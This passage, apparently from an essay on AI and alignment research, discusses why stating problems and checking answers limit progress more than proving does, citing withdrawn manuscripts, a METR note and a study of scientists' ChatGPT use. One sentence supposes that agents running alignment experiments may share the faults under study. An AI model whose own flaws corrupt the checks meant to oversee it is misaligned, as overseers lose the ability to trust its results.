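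Agent foundations has a good example of this danger, where one definition of an acceptable action meant that a system could prove every action acceptable. A proof checker would have approved those proofs, so a person had to see that the definition was useless. Trained networks leave people even more to check, because somebody also has to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for a particular model with billions of weights, and no proof checker can do that.

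More output also means more checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, says that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. Mathematicians at least agree on what a correct proof is. If agents produce thousands of alignment experiments, people will have to judge whether each one measured what it was supposed to, and the agents running them may share the faults under study.

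AI models can also pose questions, however. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate. When working out a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or criticise it. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, more often when the task needed more expertise. The study describes what scientists choose to delegate, which may lag behind what the models could do.

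In late 2026, stating the problem and checking the answer probably limit progress in alignment more than proving does. They may also limit it more than routine coding, though not yet more than the hardest engineering. Stating and checking both depend on knowing a subject well enough to notice when a precise answer addresses the wrong question, which people learn in philosophy, statistics and experimental psychology as well as in mathematics. But choosing a skill just because agents are bad at it is risky for students. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, which is less time than a master's degree takes.
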